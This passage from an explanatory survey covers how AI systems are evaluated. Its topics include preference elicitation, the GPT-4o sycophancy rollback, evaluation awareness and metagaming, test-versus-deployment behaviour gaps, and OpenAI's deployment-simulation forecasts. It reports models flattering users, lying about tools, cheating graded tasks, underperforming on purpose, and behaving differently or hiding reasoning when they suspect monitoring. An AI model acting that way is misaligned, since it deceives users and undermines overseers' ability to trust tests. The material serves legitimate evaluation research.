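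*Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes asking people repeatedly over time, so that their answers are more likely to reflect deeply held views than fleeting judgements. Averaging the answers will help if people fluctuate around a settled view, but it would blur a real change of mind. It also cannot correct an opinion that is stable only because the participant never has to live with the result. Boerstler and colleagues' participants were online volunteers allocating imaginary kidneys, and only 29 of the 82 recruits to the larger study answered every question, so the percentages may not apply to doctors or to email.

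### Judging what the system could do

A person's preference may also depend on how capable she thinks the system is. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road inland. A clip of the car driving the cliff road perfectly looks better because the car arrives sooner. But if the car will later copy that drive imperfectly, the inland road is the better one to prefer.

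The regret model discussed earlier assumes that people compare an action with the best possible behaviour. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that people instead imagine how the system they are judging would continue. To test this, they showed one group of participants a video of a simulated car driving well, a second group a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing, and a third group neither. All three groups then compared 15 pairs of clips, each with a faster drive and a more cautious one.

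People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious drives more often than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small. A randomly chosen person who had seen the crash would have given more cautious answers than a randomly chosen person who had seen the good driving about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The experiment is decent evidence that beliefs can affect preferences, but it is a poor basis for estimating how much they usually do, because the analysis included 46 people per group and only the answers they were extremely confident about.

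The researchers also worked out how much a wrong belief could cost. Suppose a labeller's estimate of the long-term value of one action is off by δ compared with the belief that would lead to the best trained policy. Under simplified conditions, with single-step clips and no random errors, they proved that

$$\text{loss in total reward} \le \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward counts if it arrives one step later. With γ = 0.9, an error of 1 point could lead to a loss of up to 10 points over the whole task, because the policy may repeat the bad choice many times.

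They then simulated labellers in a gridworld with a cliff. When the agent moved at random half the time, training on the preferences of a labeller who knew this gave an average return of −7.4, compared with −8.5 when the labeller assumed it had perfect control. Underestimating the agent could lower the return by more. An agent with perfect control got 7.9 when the labeller knew its ability and 3.5 when the labeller thought half its moves were random. But when 10% of moves were random, the agent did better if the labeller wrongly assumed there were none.

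For example, a user of an email assistant might reject drafts with jokes because she expects the assistant to get the next joke wrong. Her choices would then be a reasonable guide to training today's assistant but would understate how much she likes humour. The company may need to ask her again if it later installs a more capable language model.

### The same words, read or heard

The way a study presents the options can change which one people prefer. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) used 100 conversations between people and chatbots, each ending with two alternative replies. Some of the 94 participants read the replies, and others heard a computer voice speak the same words. Each reply received about nine ratings in each form. When the ratings were averaged, readers and listeners preferred the same reply in only 53 of the 100 conversations, about as many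 as would be expected by chance.

The averages over nine raters were fairly reliable, at 0.74 for text and 0.81 for audio on a scale where 1 is perfect. But these figures are for ratings of single replies, and a small change in the averages can reverse the order of two similar replies. Agreement between readers and listeners rose when the researchers counted only conversations with a clearer winner, so the 53% figure overstates how much they disagreed about replies that differ substantially.

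Readers and listeners both gave higher ratings to longer replies, but readers did so more strongly, perhaps because they could see the length at a glance. When explaining their choices, listeners more often mentioned the user and whether a reply would help, while readers more often mentioned detail. Favourites changed for 68% of the conversations in which the final message made sense only with the earlier ones, compared with 35% of the others.

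Neither group was wrong, since readers are the better judges of a system that sends text and listeners of one that speaks. But developers of voice assistants often convert text data to speech, and a test on the original text could misjudge what their users would like to hear. The gap between readers and listeners may be smaller when the speech is livelier than the neutral voice in the main experiment. In a follow-up, a more expressive voice brought listeners' ratings closer to readers' in one respect, how large a difference they needed before declaring a winner.

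Users who had held the original conversations also rated the replies, and the outside readers' average rating was within half a point of theirs on a 100-point scale. The listeners' average was about 7 points higher than the users', and GPT-4o's was 10 points higher for text and 18 for audio. Outsiders can therefore estimate the general level of satisfaction quite well, at least for text. However, matching averages do not show that outsiders would pick the same reply as the user in each conversation, which preference learning requires.

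### Flattery in ChatGPT

Testing a system with its own users removes many of these problems, but it can still reward the wrong thing. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025) explains how OpenAI came to release a sycophantic model. The company's offline evaluations, which are run before release on fixed sets of tasks, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with other users'. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the model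 because of the good results and later called this the wrong decision.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. People sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so training on their ratings would have made the model more likely to agree with them.

These users brought their own problems and had a stake in the answers, so Levitt and List's worries about artificial tasks explain little here. Part of the difficulty was that users rated replies before acting on them, when flattery was pleasant and bad advice had not yet harmed them. An email assistant trained in the same way might learn to praise a user's angry draft instead of suggesting that she wait until morning to send it.

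The case shows that users can rate an update favourably even when it has a serious fault. It is weaker evidence about what caused the fault, because OpenAI was explaining its own mistake and did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also did not publish figures showing how far the tests had overstated the update's quality.

### What people click on and what they ask for

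Social media companies have long relied on a different measure, engagement, which includes clicks, likes and replies. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues compared engagement with what users said they wanted. They studied Twitter (now X) in early 2023, when its default feed ranked posts largely by predicted engagement. For each participant, they collected posts from the top of this feed and the newest posts from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about each post, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

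The engagement-based feed contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents than the chronological one. Participants said its political posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those posts to the political posts in the chronological feed. But they slightly preferred the engagement-based selection overall. A single average would therefore have hidden that engagement, though a useful signal of preference in general, was misleading for political posts.

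The researchers also simulated a feed ranked by what participants said they wanted. It contained less anger and hostility, but it may also have shown people more posts that agreed with their views. The results come from one platform's algorithm at one time, and people's survey answers may be more high-minded than their real wishes.

### Which preferences should count?

Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report. Considered preferences are the ones a person would have after getting relevant information and thinking the matter over. Each kind contains information that the others may lack, so treating one as the real preference and the others as errors could discard useful evidence.

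Behaviour can reveal things that people don't know about themselves, as in the email study by Lai and colleagues. But it also reflects habit, temptation and the options available, as the political posts on Twitter suggest. Asking people directly can reveal wishes they have had no chance to act on, such as a wish for a calmer feed. However, they give up nothing by answering, and their answers may change with the wording of the question or with who is listening.

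Considered preferences seem the best guide to important decisions, but they are expensive to collect, and nobody will deliberate over every email. They also depend on who chose the information people were given. Extra time is not enough to make them stable. In the kidney study, slower answers were more often inconsistent, probably because the choices were harder.

The right standard depends partly on what the system is for. If an assistant only has to predict which of two drafts a user will click on, her later clicks are the right test. But if it is supposed to help her, the designer needs some evidence that she is better off in her own judgment. The designer can get this by asking her again once she knows the consequences. For example, a week after sending an email, she has seen the reply and can say whether she is glad she sent it. Her immediate ratings are good enough if they mostly match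 her later judgments. If she regularly regrets drafts that she liked at first, the later judgments deserve more weight, because she made them with more information.

Letting people choose between systems would provide another kind of evidence. Suppose Twitter users tried both the engagement-based feed and the one based on their stated wishes for a few weeks, and could then keep either. If most kept the second and were still content months later, that would count strongly against engagement as a measure of what they want. If they went back to the engagement-based feed and did not regret it, their survey answers would look more like good intentions than firm preferences.

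There would be more reason to trust considered preferences if people reached similar conclusions when they heard the arguments in a different order or from a different source, and kept to them when asked again. If their conclusions depended on who had briefed them, there would be little reason to trust these over their first answers. All of these checks rely on somebody's choices or reports, so none is a perfect standard. But the measures have different weaknesses, so a draft that the user picks, sends without changes and still approves of a week later is much better evidence of what she wants than one that only won a quick comparison.

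## Do models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested?

People sometimes behave better when they know a researcher is watching, which is one reason Levitt and List distrusted laboratory measures of generosity. A gridworld agent cannot react this way, because it receives only numbers, even for a supervisor, and could not learn from them that its world is a test.

Language models are trained on text that includes papers about benchmarks and sometimes the benchmarks themselves. They can also detect signs that a task is artificial, such as an inbox in which every email is perfectly spelled or a confidential file left where the model is bound to find it. This evaluation awareness is a fairly new problem for AI researchers, although Campbell and Stanley described its human equivalent in 1963.

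Recognising a test is different from mentioning it or acting on it. Suppose a tester asks an email assistant to send a confidential contract to an outsider. The assistant may recognise the request as a test, write this in its chain of thought (the reasoning that many models produce before they answer), and refuse for that reason, when it would have sent the contract for a real user. But a model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, or write that it is probably being tested and then do what it would have done anyway. Researchers can observe what the model writes and does, but they have to infer what it has recognised.

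### How well models recognise tests

The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently* describes a study by Needham and colleagues (2025). They collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets, divided evenly between chat tests, real chats, tests of agents (language models that carry out tasks with software tools) and real uses of agents. Nine models judged whether each transcript came from a test, answering five differently worded versions of the question. Two people did the same task.

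The researchers scored these judgements on a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Such a score is usually the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, with 0.83 overall. It scored 0.95 on agent tasks, where the people scored 0.996. Chats were harder, with the best models scoring between 0.71 and 0.77 and the people scoring 0.81.

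Some models pointed to formatting or artificial web pages as signs of a test, and the best ones named the benchmark. The models were also good at working out what a test was for. When told that a transcript came from a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly identified whether the test concerned safety or ability 93% of the time.

All the models labelled too many transcripts as tests. A model that does this can still score highly if it gives tests higher suspicion ratings than real conversations. But it makes a simple count of recognised tests misleading. If a model labels 80% of tests and 60% of real conversations as tests, the 80% mostly reflects a general tendency to label transcripts as tests.

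The question itself may have made the models more suspicious, since some took being asked about tests as a sign that they were in one. The study is good evidence that models from 2024 and 2025 could often identify a test when asked about a finished transcript, but weaker evidence that they noticed tests unprompted during a task.

### Where the suspicion comes from

Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, examined unprompted suspicion in OpenAI's o3 model. They use "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how someone will score or supervise its work, when that reasoning goes beyond the story in the task. This is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can metagame without deciding whether it is in a test, in training or in real use.

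Researchers repeatedly gave o3 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, during a stage of training that was meant to improve its abilities and came before any safety training. The share of cases in which its reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. Metagaming, which includes this kind of reasoning, also rose on difficult engineering tasks. Longer reasoning does not explain the rise, because metagaming also increased in tests where the reasoning stayed about the same length.

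A likely explanation is that guessing how a task will be scored helps a model earn reward on many kinds of task. If so, reinforcement learning, including RLHF, may encourage metagaming even when nobody intends it.

*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes whether the published transcripts show metagaming. In one of the disputed transcripts, a model answers a question from a dataset about models' knowledge of their own situation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give an example from that dataset in which the model is asked whether the question itself is part of how developers oversee it, and it is hard to see how a model could answer that without thinking about oversight. The objection is weaker against the rise from 2% to 20.6%, because the researchers compared the same kinds of test at different stages of training.

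### Reports on the newest models

Developers found plenty of evaluation awareness in the models they released in 2026. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card (the developer's report on its testing), quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo found no serious misalignment in preliminary tests, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo did not think the tests provided much evidence.

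METR, which also evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work (METR, 2026). METR's main disagreement was that evaluation awareness might have weakened the alignment tests. It also pointed to some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed.

According to Business Standard's summary, Anthropic acknowledged in its 2026 Risk Report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe and that its ways of measuring this are imperfect. The company added that models may also understand how people monitor them in real use better than researchers think.

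The trend continued in November 2026, when OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, which it had released in September (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

The number of remarks a model makes about being tested can rise for other reasons, though. hugobowne's notes in *Evaluation Awareness* report that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more of these remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed most of the increase to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them, rather than to a large change in how it reasoned about tests.

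### What a good score might mean

Suppose an email assistant respects its user's wishes 95% of the time when it suspects a test and 70% of the time when it doesn't. It suspects a test in 80% of test cases and 10% of real ones. It will then score 90% in the test but succeed only 72.5% of the time in real use. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the general rule is

$$\text{test score} - \text{real score} = (p_{\text{test}} - p_{\text{use}})\,(s_{\text{suspects}} - s_{\text{does not}})$$

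Here p is how often the assistant suspects a test in each setting, and s is how often it succeeds with and without that suspicion. The test score is too high if suspicion improves behaviour and too low if suspicion makes it worse. If suspicion has no effect, how often the assistant recognises a test does not matter. The gap between test and real-world performance is also small if the assistant suspects tests everywhere, so a model that constantly mistakes real users for testers may be easier to evaluate than one that can tell them apart.

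A high score cannot show whether the assistant has learned to keep confidences in general or only when someone may be grading it. The perfect score of the agent in the corridor was ambiguous in the same way.

OpenAI and Apollo found evidence that models behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, in a 2025 study described in The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*. The researchers tested models for covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. These actions became more common when the researchers removed remarks about being tested from a model's reasoning, and less common when they added such remarks. Because the researchers edited the reasoning directly, this is stronger evidence of cause than a correlation would be.

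In the same study, a training method reduced covert actions in o3 from 13.0% to 0.4%. The training also made the model mention tests more explicitly, so part of the improvement may have occurred only in tests. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's growing awareness of being tested might have affected the results.

Evaluation awareness probably distorts tests of widely shared values more than tests of individual taste. A model that recognises a test can easily guess that testers want it to be honest and to protect private information, but it can't work out from this that a particular user hates exclamation marks, although it might try harder to find out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's results mainly concern safety and do not show how much evaluation awareness affects a personal assistant's ability to learn its user's preferences.

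### When models do worse in tests

Recognising a test does not always make a model behave better. During the stage of o3's training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, metagaming increased on many alignment tests while misbehaviour stayed about as common or rose. A model may correctly recognise an alignment test but guess wrongly what the test rewards. For example, it might conclude that it should follow every instruction when the tester wants it to refuse a dangerous one.

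Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, directly compared test behaviour with real use. They tested whether six models, working as agents, respected warnings they came across during a task, then looked for comparable situations in anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) gives the detailed figures.

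All six models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in real use. Their reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

The purpose a model attributed to the test seems to have mattered more than whether it recognised that it was being tested. When a model correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. The success rate was only 22.8% when a model thought it was being tested on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads and the model is supposed to ignore them. This is probably because a model that mistakes a genuine warning for an attacker's trick has a reason to disregard it.

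Hsu and Arnesen tested this experimentally. Telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. This may have given them little new information, since they already mentioned a test in most cases. Telling them the correct purpose raised their scores substantially, and telling them the wrong purpose lowered them.

The experiment shows that a model's beliefs about a test's purpose can change its score. Those beliefs may not account for the whole gap, because the test cases only roughly matched the real ones and may have been harder. The study covered six models from one company, so it cannot establish that safety tests usually understate good behaviour. It shows only that a developer cannot assume that awareness of being tested has inflated a score.

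The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in real use. Similarly, tests with programmed teachers and simulated judges sometimes ranked methods or systems correctly but gave inaccurate estimates of how well they would perform.

In an experiment at Anthropic, a model even more clearly behaved worse when it was graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts how Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Claude on faulty, automatically graded tasks, which taught it to cheat. On ungraded alignment tasks, the model behaved no worse than the ordinary version, and it refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to help by telling it that they would grade its answer and making the grader clearly visible. A test with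 an obvious grader would therefore have made this model look more dangerous than it was for most users. The training was deliberately bad, so the experiment shows what can happen rather than how released models usually behave.

### Making tests more realistic

Developers try to remove the signs that identify a test. Anthropic starts some scenarios from real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic computer systems, according to Business Standard. OpenAI replays real conversations with new models. Digital Today's *OpenAI unveils Deployment Simulation to predict AI risks* reports that this sharply reduced the rate at which models recognised that they were being tested, which OpenAI had measured at 99.72% for GPT-5.2 in existing tests.

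A test that starts from a real conversation can still become unrealistic. If the agent asks for a file that the original agent never opened, the tester needs another language model to invent its contents. If the invented file contradicts one that the agent has already read, the agent may realise that the setting is artificial. OpenAI says that newer models are better at spotting such inconsistencies, so they may recognise a test that seemed realistic to older models.

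Researchers cannot easily verify that a more realistic test has worked. They usually count how often models mention being tested, but a model may stop mentioning it without becoming any less aware of it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya met this problem when they compared o3 at the end of its ability training with the released version. In a test that put the model under pressure to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases in the earlier version to 2.7% in the released one, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. They could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about grading.

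In a test of whether the model would underperform on purpose, metagaming instead rose from 23.5% to 54.5% and misbehaviour from 1.7% to 10.8%. So the later training did not remove metagaming in general. Penalising a model for writing such thoughts might make matters worse, because the model could learn to avoid detection.

Researchers can leave out transcripts in which a model mentions a test, as Anthropic did when choosing the main case studies for a 2026 audit of its models. But Anthropic called this far from enough, since a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. Asking the model afterwards whether it was being tested is also unreliable, because the question may create the suspicion. Testers can allow for this by asking the same question about real conversations. If the model says it was being tested just as often in those, its answers are no evidence that it can tell tests from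 real use.

Varying what the model is told about the task's purpose is a better check, since it does not depend on the model reporting its suspicions. The tester can run the same task with a correct statement of its purpose, a wrong one and none, as Hsu and Arnesen did. If the score hardly changes, the model's guesses about the purpose probably have little influence on it. A large change means the score depends heavily on those guesses, and the tester needs evidence from real use before trusting it.

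Averages over all real use may hide how often a model suspects a test when a mistake would be serious. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of a sample of internal Codex conversations, whereas the models in Hsu and Arnesen's study mentioned a test in at least 4.6% of the real cases studied. The studies used different models and methods, and Hsu and Arnesen also picked situations with warnings, which look more like safety tests than ordinary traffic does.

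Anthropic plans to keep monitoring models in real use so that its safety case does not depend entirely on realistic tests. OpenAI does the same, but cautions that monitors can miss misbehaviour and that rare failures may take a long time to appear. A model that behaves well because it expects to be monitored could also behave differently when it believes nobody is checking.

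## Can tests built from real conversations predict behaviour after release?

Monitoring a model in real use reveals faults only after they have reached users. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues look for faults earlier by replaying old conversations with a new model, a method they call Deployment Simulation. They did not study value learning, and most of the faults they counted, such as lying about tools, would annoy almost any user. But they forecast how often each fault would occur and then checked the forecasts against real use, which hardly any of the tests in earlier sections allowed.

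### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete everything after it.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. For each kind on the list, a language model with fixed instructions grades every reply. The share of replies it flags is the forecast, which the researchers then freeze.
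5. After the release, the same grader checks real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT to soften a complaint to her landlord, then asked it to check that the cited law was real. The test replays the conversation up to that second request, and the new model writes the reply. If the model claims to have looked up the law but didn't, the grader marks the reply as a lie about tool use.

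Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. About 700,000 of the conversations came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 use in March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concerned harmful content, such as hate or encouragement of emotional dependence, and nine concerned conduct, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. The sample covered only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data, and left out business accounts and any conversation with an attached file.

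### How good were the forecasts?

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know which faults will become more common. To predict this, OpenAI usually uses deliberately difficult prompts, which are real messages that made earlier models misbehave. These prompts cover nine of the harmful-content categories, so the three model changes gave 27 cases for comparing the methods. In 13 of these cases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

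The whole difference comes from five cases. Three concerned extremism, where the difficult prompts drew no bad replies from any model and so predicted no change. The other two concerned help with violent crime. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, so neither was much better than chance.

The forecast rates were usually within the right order of magnitude. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, and the correlation between forecast and real rates, on a logarithmic scale, was 0.91 across 60 forecasts. The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some faults are a hundred times more common than others, and any method that gets those differences roughly right will have a high correlation.

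The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, as faults per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

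In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The real rate of calculator hacking was 21 times what the simulation forecast, but the simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple.

The researchers had planned to test whether the simulation beat the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay as it was under GPT-5.2. The simulation did better in 11 of the 20 categories but had no overall advantage (p = 0.66). They scored the forecasts with the same kind of logarithmic penalty that engineers use to fit reward models, which gives most weight to common faults. The simulation's success on lying about tools almost exactly cancelled its failure on inventing facts, and calculator hacking made its total score worse than that of the simple forecast.

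Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. This comparison favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in every one of those categories. A developer also does not know beforehand which categories will change that much.

Before a release, only forecasts of the new model's behaviour are available. Eight of the 20 forecasts differed from the real rate under GPT-5.2 by a factor of at least 1.5. Five of those eight rates then moved in the predicted direction. The simulation predicted that the other three (harassment, inventing facts and calculator hacking) would fall, but they all rose. Wrongly predicting a fall is more dangerous than wrongly predicting a rise, because it gives false reassurance. For their own test of direction, the researchers compared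 two simulated rates instead of a simulated rate and a real one. This is a fairer test of the method, because any constant bias in the simulation cancels out.

The team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. It then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The first set was not significantly more accurate than either the estimates from the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. The second set was clearly more accurate than the prompt estimates (p = 0.006). After seeing the results, the researchers found a mistake that had made those estimates look worse than they were, and correcting it raised the p-value to 0.047. They say this figure should not count as confirmation. Their openness makes the study more credible, but the evidence that the method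 could have guided the decision to release GPT-5.4 is weaker than the 12 out of 13 suggests.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay doesn't work like the real product. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Let F be the forecast from the old model's conversations, S the simulated rate from the new model's own conversations, and R the rate in real use. Then

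$$\frac{F}{R} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{S}{R}$$

The first ratio on the right reflects the change in conversations, since the model and the replay are the same in F and S. The second reflects the effect of the replay, since S and R come from the same model and the same kind of conversation. The two errors can cancel and make the forecast right by luck, for example if the old conversations double the simulated rate and the replay halves it.

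The replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. For calculator hacking, this means the replay alone understated the rate at least eightfold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the replays through different software from the live product. They say they have since fixed this.

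This is encouraging, because engineers can repair a replay more easily than they can predict what users will ask next year. However, all four models did similar jobs for similar users, so users had little reason to change what they asked. Once an email assistant can send messages by itself, it will get requests that nobody made to the old version, and replaying old requests cannot show how it will handle the new ones.

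Rates shifted over time even while the model stayed the same. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. The researchers now think they should have sampled only the most recent conversations.

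### Could the model tell it was a replay?

The researchers used three measures of evaluation awareness to check whether GPT-5.2 could distinguish replays from real use. The figures are percentages of conversations or test cases.

| | Real use | Replay | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second copy of the model, when asked, calls it a test | 5.38 | 5.12 | almost 100 |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018 | 0.007 | 1.2 to 26.8 |
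| The model's reasoning concerns scoring or oversight | 0.12 | 0.076 | 61.9 to 76.0 |

The replays were far closer to real use than to the alignment tests on every measure. Ordinary programming and maths tests were also easy to recognise, often from their format, such as a request for a file called solution.py. When the model misclassified real use as a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with homework.

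These replays were an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. A new model that continues an older model's conversation may detect that the earlier replies differ in style from its own.

Agent sessions are harder to replay, since a programming agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task. Running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict, so the researchers used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI staff, then showed GPT-5.4 pairs of endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that date, a database of past tool responses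 and read-only network services.

A more capable model might still distinguish these tests from real use, so OpenAI said in December 2026 that it has to keep checking its forecasts against behaviour after release.

### How many conversations are enough?

A replay can only reveal faults that occur in the sampled conversations. If a fault occurs in a share p of conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in n of them is

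$$P(\text{at least one}) = 1 - (1 - p)^n$$

To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, a test needs about 3/p conversations, where p is the fraction of conversations with the fault. A fault that occurs in 3 of every 100,000 conversations therefore needs about 100,000 conversations. One that occurs once in ten million needs about 30 million, far more than the 1.3 million in this study. OpenAI puts the detection limit of its own experiments at about one fault in 200,000 messages.

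The rule also works in reverse. If an engineer replays 300 of a user's old requests to an email assistant and finds no faults, she can be fairly confident only that the fault rate is below 1%. At 20 emails a day, a 1% rate would still mean one faulty email every five days, on average.

A single case proves that a fault exists but gives a poor estimate of its rate. One case in 100,000 is compatible with a true rate between about one in 4 million and one in 18,000. Williams and colleagues used a stricter standard for new kinds of misbehaviour, assuming that their audit would catch one if it occurred at least ten times. With 700,000 conversations, this also gives a limit of about 0.003%, since a fault that common would occur about 20 times on average and so would very likely occur at least ten times.

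The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. When the researchers ran the audit on a simulation of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, which first appeared with that model. The audit can therefore find a new kind of misbehaviour, but calculator hacking was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it.

These calculations assume that the grader makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flags one harmless reply in 10,000, 100,000 conversations will produce about ten false alarms along with the three real faults, and somebody has to read all of them. A developer can reduce the number of conversations needed by sampling risky ones more heavily and correcting for this afterwards, though she has to guess where the rare faults are. For example, if she includes ten times as many conversations about medicines as occur in ordinary use, each fault found in them counts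 as a tenth of one.

### A version for outsiders

Only the developer can replay its users' private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether outsiders could instead use WildChat, the public collection that Suh and colleagues used to train their user simulator. WildChat's users agreed to have their conversations published in exchange for free access to older OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

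Five newer OpenAI models each wrote a new final reply for about 100,000 of these conversations. A language model graded the replies in 19 categories, and the researchers compared the results with the rates in real use. The correlation was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. For three of the models, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

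An outsider may care more about which of two models is safer. Tests built from WildChat conversations identified the safer model 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They are useful as a first indication, but would be wrong in more than a third of comparisons.

The forecasts were much worse in six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, including lying about tools and claiming to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times larger in these categories than in the others. That is hard to reconcile with the average error they report across eight categories that include these six, which is only 3.6 times. The larger figure comes from raw rates, so a few rates close to zero may account for most of it. It is still plausible that the forecasts were worse in these categories, since people in 2023 rarely asked a chatbot to carry out long tasks with tools.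 The real rates also came from ChatGPT, where such tasks are less common than in Codex, so WildChat might predict the behaviour of true agents even less well.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error across the eight categories from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. Accuracy fell most for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without knowing how sure the model was.

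Sheahan and Carroll then tested 15 models from four companies. They gave each model 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 check each reply for misalignment. They compared the results with published scores from Petri, which Anthropic describes as an open-source tool for auditing models in simulated environments. Petri generates long scenarios meant to provoke serious misconduct, such as deceiving a user or evading oversight, whereas the WildChat prompts came from short, everyday chats. The two methods still ranked the 11 models that appeared in both almost identically, with a correlation of 0.973, and they agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

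Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations for the agreement between the tests, and do not know which is right. The first is that everyday chats reveal a general tendency to behave well that extends to high-stakes situations. If so, a test that takes few resources to run could warn of dangerous behaviour. The second is that Petri's overall score depends largely on ordinary failures, such as inventing facts or following instructions badly. In that case, the tests would agree because both measure general quality, and Petri's total would be a poor measure of the serious misconduct it is meant to find.

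The second reading seems safer to act on. Newer models tended to do better on both tests, and if scores on two tests both improve with newer models, the tests will produce similar rankings even if they measure different things. Comparing models of the same age would help distinguish the two readings, as would scoring Petri's most serious scenarios on their own. The judge may also have favoured OpenAI's models. The ranking hardly changed with a judge based on o3, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

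### Conversations that change course

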